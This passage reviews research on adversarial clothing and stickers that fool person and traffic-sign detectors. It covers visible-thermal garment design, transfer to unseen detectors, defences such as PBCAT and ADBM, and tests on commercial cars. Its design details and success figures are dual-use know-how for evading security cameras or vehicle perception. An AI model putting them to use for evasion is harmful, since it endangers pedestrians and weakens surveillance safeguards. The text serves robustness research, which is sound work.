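In the 2026 study of visible-thermal clothing, Zhu and colleagues divided the surface between the two sensors. Each small cell of the garment carries either printed colour or metal film, never both:

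X = p · (printed colour, body heat) + (1 − p) · (film colour, film heat)

Here p is 1 for a printed cell and 0 for a film cell. A printed cell can have any colour but shows the wearer's normal warmth. A film cell looks cold to the thermal camera, and its visible colour is fixed.

Materials and colours are hard to choose together, because work on a cell's colour is wasted if the cell later becomes film. At each step, the program picks cells at random and improves their colours while keeping their material fixed. In the remaining cells, it keeps the colours fixed and improves the choice of material. In simulation, this raised the success rate against a thermal version of the detector YOLOv11 from 46.4% to 99.4%.

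The team attacked detectors that combine the two images at different stages. An early-fusion detector merges the images before analysing them, a mid-fusion detector merges the signals inside the network, and a late-fusion detector merges the finished detections. The team also attacked a pair of independent YOLOv11 detectors, one for each camera.

Five volunteers took part in the physical trial, in groups of two to four. The team filmed them with both cameras at once, indoors and outdoors, from morning to nightfall, from every side and at distances of 2 to 15 m. The 116 videos yielded 5,220 pairs of images. The table shows attack success rates at a confidence threshold of 0.6, and its last three columns come from the physical trial.

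| Detector | New clothing, simulation | New clothing | Ordinary clothes | Earlier flat patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 100.0% | 73.5% | 15.2% | 33.4% |
| Mid fusion | 100.0% | 76.5% | 19.6% | 33.3% |
| Late fusion | 99.8% | 79.2% | 15.3% | 27.6% |
| YOLOv11, visible | 98.8% | 61.2% | 9.4% | 21.0% |
| YOLOv11, thermal | 99.4% | 64.4% | 11.6% | 22.2% |
| Average | 99.6% | 71.0% | 14.2% | 27.5% |

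A random mixture of print and film did no better than ordinary clothes, so the gain came from the design. The comparison with the flat patch is less informative, because the trial covered all angles and a flat patch cannot work from behind.

The success rate fell by almost 29 percentage points from simulation to the physical trial, even though the team had built its 3D models from real thermal photographs. The detectors also performed better in simulation, where they missed fewer than 0.5% of people in ordinary clothes, compared with 14.2% in the trial. Some of the people who went undetected in the new clothing would therefore have been missed in ordinary clothes too.

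The average of 71.0% also treats the two YOLOv11 detectors separately. A cautious engineer would have the system react if either detector finds a person, so it would fail only when both miss. Given their separate miss rates, both must miss in between 26% and 61% of image pairs, depending on how often the misses coincide. If the misses were independent, the figure would be about 39%. A second sensor used this way may therefore help more than you would expect from the average.

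### Few wearers and low cameras

The 2022 and 2023 clothing trials were smaller than their image counts suggest. The 192 frames for each garment came from six videos of three people, and frames from the same slow turn resemble one another. The three actors in 2023 were all 175 to 178 cm tall and 25 to 27 years old. The results are good evidence that the clothes can work, but a weak basis for estimating how often they would work on a child or a heavier person.

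The cameras were also at heights that favored the attacks, 1.38 m above the ground in 2022 and 1.55 m in 2023. Those heights are plausible for a camera on a car but low for a surveillance camera, which looks down on heads and shoulders and sees less of a shirt. For this reason, another team mounted its cameras at 3 m indoors and 5 m outdoors in *AdvSerial* (2026). A clothing trial from those heights would be a fairer test of the claim that a wearer can evade security cameras.

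### Attackers who do not know the detector

Nearly all the success rates above come from white-box attacks. Zhu and colleagues also tested their visible-thermal patterns on other detectors in simulation. They designed one pattern against several models together, as in the 2017 competition, using the early-, mid- and late-fusion detectors and YOLOv11. The last four columns show results for detectors that were not used to design any of the patterns.

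| Pattern designed for | YOLOv11 | RPN-E | AR-CNN | RPN-L | D-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One early-fusion detector | 1.0% | 95.4% | 67.8% | 96.2% | 48.6% |
| One late-fusion detector | 0.8% | 91.2% | 71.2% | 97.0% | 91.8% |
| Several architectures | 96.2% | 94.8% | 76.4% | 97.4% | 99.0% |

The 1.0% in the first row is not directly comparable with the combined pattern's 76% to 99% on unseen detectors, because the detectors are different. On the four unseen detectors, the early-fusion pattern averaged 77%, the late-fusion pattern 88% and the combined pattern 92%, so the average gain from combining them was modest. The main benefit to an attacker is protection against a near-total failure like the one on YOLOv11, provided the design includes a detector of the right kind.

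The August 2026 trial of thermal clothing gives physical evidence on whether keeping a detector secret protects it from attack. Zhu and colleagues found that a garment designed only for YOLOv9 hid people from DINO, a detector with a quite different architecture, in 19% of images. A garment designed for three detectors, none of them DINO, did so in 57%. Against YOLOv8, a close relative of YOLOv9, the rates were 50% and 68% respectively. Secrecy therefore makes attacks harder, but a manufacturer could not rely on it alone.

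## Making detectors robust, and tests on commercial systems

If a manufacturer cannot rely on keeping its detector secret, the detector has to withstand attackers who know how it works. Hu's group has published several defences with that aim since 2022, most of them led by Xiao Li. They do far better than the 2017 denoiser against such attackers, though none restores normal accuracy.

### A robust starting point

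A detector has a backbone, which turns the image into features such as edges and textures, and further layers that use those features to draw and label boxes around objects. Developers usually start with a backbone already trained to classify over a million ImageNet photographs, add the other layers, and train the whole detector on a much smaller set of images with labeled boxes.

Earlier defences used adversarial training only in the last stage, when the detector is trained on the smaller detection dataset. Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, argue that this is too late because the backbone is already vulnerable and the smaller dataset cannot fix it. They start with a backbone adversarially trained on ImageNet (several are free to download). They then train the whole detector on adversarial examples, but update the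 backbone at a tenth of the usual learning rate so that it stays robust.

The table shows average precision for the Faster R-CNN detector on a set of images covering 20 kinds of object. The perturbation bound was 8/255, and the attacker knew everything about the defended detector.

| Training | Clean images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80.4% | 0.1% |
| Adversarial, ordinary backbone | 58.5% | 19.0% |
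| Adversarial, robust backbone | 69.7% | 32.2% |

The robust backbone helped in both columns, but the defence still lowered the score on clean images by almost 11 points. On COCO, a harder dataset with 80 kinds of object, the drop was 13 points. Small objects remained a particular weakness. On a stricter version of average precision, Faster R-CNN scored 15.0% for small objects in clean COCO images and 5.6% under attack. This matters most for driving when a pedestrian is far away and so appears small in the image.

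Li and colleagues also retested three earlier defences, including AARD, which had a published average precision of 41.5% under attack. Earlier tests had let the attack change each pixel by the full 8 levels at every step. When the total change was still limited to 8 levels but each step was 2 levels, AARD scored 0.7%, worse than the same detector with no defence. AARD relied on a component that recognises doctored images, which failed to detect a series of small changes.

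### Training against patches and clothes

The backbone recipe prepares a detector for faint changes to an image, but not for clothes with conspicuous adversarial patterns. PBCAT, a training method that Li and colleagues published in 2025, therefore adds visible patches to the training images.

Each object in a training image has a 50% chance of getting a patch. The program places it at random around the middle of the object's box, because a patch in a fixed position would give away where the box is. It divides the patch into 64 squares, uses the gradient to measure how strongly each one affects the detector's loss, and keeps the 32 with the most effect. It can change pixels in those squares by up to 64/255. It also adds a faint change of at most 4/255 to the whole image, so the total change is

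δ = M · δ_patch + δ_faint

where M is 1 inside the chosen squares and 0 everywhere else. The same calculation that updates the detector also supplies the gradient for strengthening the attack, which keeps the cost down. Training took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 for the backbone recipe.

Larger patches made the detector less robust to adversarial clothing, though they might seem a more direct preparation for it. In a version with 16 squares, doubling the patch's width cut average precision against the group's 2022 clothing texture from 50.8% to 24.6%. Li and colleagues guess that a big patch destroys too much of the object for the detector to learn from. Patches without the faint change hardly helped against the texture, with an average precision of 1.6%.

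In the main test, they attacked each defended Faster R-CNN using full knowledge of its defence. The first two columns show results on photographs of people, and the other three show results on people rendered from a 3D model.

| Defence | Photographs, no attack | Photographs, patch | Rendered, no attack | 2022 texture | 2023 camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 37.3% | 86.4% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
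| Jedi | 92.3% | 64.4% | 88.1% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Backbone recipe | 95.9% | 56.1% | 92.5% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| PBCAT | 95.4% | 77.6% | 92.5% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

Of ten defences that do not make the detector itself robust to small changes, Jedi, which finds and removes patches, did best against patches. None of the ten scored above 6% against either kind of clothing. The backbone recipe did much better, although it was not designed for clothing.

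PBCAT lowers clean accuracy by only 0.8 points on the photographs. The drop may be larger on harder images, since PBCAT builds on the backbone recipe, which lost 13 points on COCO.

The protection also varies widely between detectors. With PBCAT, DN-DETR, a detector with a different design, scored 56.8% against the camouflage but only 16.8% against the texture. A third detector, FCOS, scored 55.1% against the texture but only 26.0% against the camouflage. An attacker would choose whichever garment works, so the lower figure is the better guide to each detector's protection. Even the Faster R-CNN results may be slightly too high, because Li and colleagues used the same clothing attacks to compare settings such as the number of squares.

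All of those figures come from digital tests. The physical evidence is four videos of people wearing the group's earlier adversarial clothes, in which the trained detector found the wearers in most frames. Those clothes were not designed to beat PBCAT, so the videos show only how it performs against an attacker who doesn't know about the defense. Li and colleagues also left out the YOLO detectors, which the group attacked in much of its clothing work, because no one had published robust backbones for them.

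### Why the 2026 clothing still got through

In their 2026 study of visible-thermal clothing, Zhu and colleagues tried eight defences and found that the attack still succeeded at least 70% of the time. This could seem to contradict the PBCAT results.

The eight defences that Zhu and colleagues tested did not include PBCAT or the backbone recipe, the forms of adversarial training that had worked best against clothing. Four were older ways of altering an image before the detector receives it, such as JPEG compression. Three were newer defences against patches, including Jedi and NAPGuard, which had also failed against clothing in the PBCAT tests. The eighth was adversarial training, for which Zhu and colleagues cite only a 2014 paper on the fast gradient sign method.

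It is not known whether PBCAT would stop the visible-thermal clothing, because its published tests cover only ordinary cameras and half of the clothing's effect depends on the thermal camera. Zhao, Xiong and colleagues (2026) apply adversarial training to thermal detectors in *Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling*. They teach the detector which kinds of object usually look warmer than others, a relation that holds up fairly well under attack, and report better accuracy on both clean and attacked images for six detectors.

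### Cleaning the image with a diffusion model

Like the 2017 denoiser, ADBM cleans an image before the classifier receives it. It does this with a diffusion model, the kind of network that many image generators use. These models learn to turn random noise into a picture by removing a little noise at a time.

An existing defence, DiffPure, adds random noise to a suspicious image to drown out the attacker's changes, then has a diffusion model remove all the noise together. Too little added noise leaves some of the attack in place, and too much destroys the picture. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, trace part of the problem to the diffusion model's training, in which it only ever met clean pictures with noise on top. They retrain it on attacked ones:

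x_t = √a_t · (x₀ + ε_a) + √(1 − a_t) · ε − k_t · ε_a

Here x₀ is the clean image, ε_a is the attacker's change, ε is random noise, and a_t is the share of the image's signal that remains at noise level t. At the noisiest level, k_t is 0, so the attack is fully present. As the noise decreases, k_t rises to 1 and cancels the attack, leaving the clean image. The network thus learns to turn an attacked image back into a clean one. Training searches for changes that still fool the classifier after cleaning, and it does not modify the classifier.

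Athalye and Carlini broke the denoiser in 2018 by attacking it together with its classifier, and Li and colleagues tested diffusion-based cleaning the same way. The cleaning adds different noise on every run, so they averaged the gradient over 20 runs at each of the attack's 200 steps. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, DiffPure's accuracy under this attack was 45.8%, down from the published 71.3%. They then used the attack on ADBM with a larger classifier. The table compares the results with those of a strong adversarially trained model, which they attacked with a standard suite suited to that kind of defence.

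| Defence | Clean images | Limit on each pixel (8/255) | Limit on total change | Limit on squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 93.3% | 70.7% | 8.5% | 29.0% |
| DiffPure | 92.5% | 42.2% | 44.3% | 60.8% |
| ADBM | 91.9% | 47.7% | 49.6% | 63.3% |

Adversarial training and ADBM both used only the first kind of attack during training. Adversarial training did much better than ADBM against that kind and much worse against the other two, so the choice between them depends on how well a developer can predict the attack. ADBM's gain over DiffPure is modest.

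Unlike the denoiser, ADBM therefore keeps some of its accuracy when the attacker knows about the cleaning step. Its score of 47.7% could still fall, as DiffPure's did from 71% to about 51% and then to 46% when different researchers improved the attack. Against attackers who did not know about the cleaning step, ADBM averaged 93.2% on photographs of house numbers, almost its accuracy with no attack, but the denoiser had also done well in that easier kind of test.

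ADBM protects classifiers, and its main tests use small images. Li and colleagues lacked the resources to run it on the full ImageNet collection. The cleaning model is also a large extra network that has to run on every image.

### Recognising objects by their parts

Hu also hopes that models closer to human vision will be harder to fool. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness*. They built on a psychological theory that people recognise an object by dividing it into parts and noting how the parts fit together.

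Their model, ROCK, first marks which pixels belong to which part, such as a bird's head or torso. It then checks the result against simple rules, for example that a bird's head joins its torso. For each category, it adds up the expected joins it finds, weighted by how common each is in the training images, and picks the category with the highest score.

On a dataset with ten kinds of object, ROCK and ordinary networks were about equally accurate on clean images. Under a standard set of strong attacks at 1/255, ROCK kept 23.3% accuracy, while the best ordinary network kept 3.9%. At 2/255, ROCK's accuracy fell to 5.7%. Adversarial training made a much bigger difference. With it, the best ordinary network kept 28.8% accuracy at 8/255, and ROCK kept 33.1%.

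Even these gains may be overstated. The rule-checking step gives yes-or-no answers, so an attacker cannot compute a gradient through it. The team tried five ways around this, but the same group later conceded in *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) that the step could have made ROCK look more robust than it is.

The newer work drops the rules and uses parts only as an additional task during training, so the finished model is no slower. It needed far more data, and 50 people spent about 8,000 hours outlining parts in 100,000 images. Li and colleagues report that the model beats strong adversarial training on the full ImageNet collection, but it also relies on adversarial training. Learning about parts therefore seems to help when added to the standard defence. The model is still far less robust than human vision, and the approach draws on psychology rather than on the wiring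 of the brain, which Hu also studies.

### What a missed frame means for a car

Nearly all the results so far come from testing models on single images. A car receives many images a second, and its software combines them before acting. A tracker can keep following a pedestrian whom the detector misses for a moment, and radar may detect the person anyway. To avoid braking for a false detection, however, a tracker may ignore an object until the detector has found it several times in a row, which helps the attacker.

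If a garment hides its wearer in 71% of frames, the average for the visible-thermal clothing, and each frame is independent, the wearer has about a 3% chance of staying hidden for ten frames in a row. But successive frames look alike, so whatever fools the detector in one will often fool it in the next, and the real chance is probably somewhere between 3% and 71%. An imperfect defence is likewise more useful than its score suggests, since it may only have to work in some of the frames.

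Some of the group's clothes work only within seven or eight metres, but a car travelling at 50 km/h has to start braking from much farther away. Even on a dry road, it needs about 14 metres to stop, plus the distance it travels before the brakes engage.

*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) studies this gap. It tests three published attacks on four detectors, together with the tracking, planning and control software that would follow them in a car, and measures outcomes such as collisions. The paper identifies weaknesses that keep the attacks from having much effect on the vehicle, then proposes SysAdv, an attack designed to take the rest of the system into account.

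### Tests on cars people can buy

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested three published attacks, from 2018, 2019 and 2022, on four recent car models from major brands. They wanted to see whether stickers could keep the cars from recognising a stop sign or a 25 mph speed limit sign. They designed the stickers on two publicly available detectors because the cars' own software is secret.

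That made 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and detector, and they ran each three times. The car recognised the sign every time in 28 combinations and missed it every time in the other two, both of which tested the same car's stop-sign recognition. The attacks' overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in their inventors' tests on unfamiliar research models.

One likely reason is memory. Wang and colleagues showed parked cars a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car might recognise it. An attack with a 90% chance of success at each of ten independent moments would work at all ten only 35% of the time. When Wang and colleagues took memory into account, some attacks with published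 success rates of 50% to 90% succeeded at most 6.6% of the time, even with full knowledge of the detector. Memory makes attacks that use fake signs easier, because a single false detection is enough.

However, memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that missed the stop sign had it. The result also doesn't fully apply to pedestrians. They move, so a car can't rely for long on where it last detected them. Wang and colleagues note that ordinary tracking usually keeps an object for three seconds at most.

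One interpretation of this evidence is that research trials overstate the danger to products, because they mostly measure success on single frames and the attacker usually has a copy of the detector. The attacks' poor results on real cars and the study of whole driving systems both fit that view.

The other reading is that the product tests understate the danger. The newest of the three attacks dated from 2022, and nobody adapted the stickers to the cars. The cars also drove at only 5 mph, the limit in the rooftop car park. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres to a sign at 5 mph, but under four at 30 mph, which gives it far fewer chances to recognise the sign. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that its signs consistently fooled a commercial car in real driving conditions, without access to the car's model.

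Both readings are partly right. A success rate per frame is a poor estimate of how often a car would hit someone, which the group's clothing trials did not measure. But the 6.7% is not a general level of risk either, because it averages many complete failures with two complete successes. In one of those successes, the attack worked on the car every time, although its inventors had reported a success rate of only 18.9% on unfamiliar models, and an attacker who can rent the same car can find that out in an afternoon.
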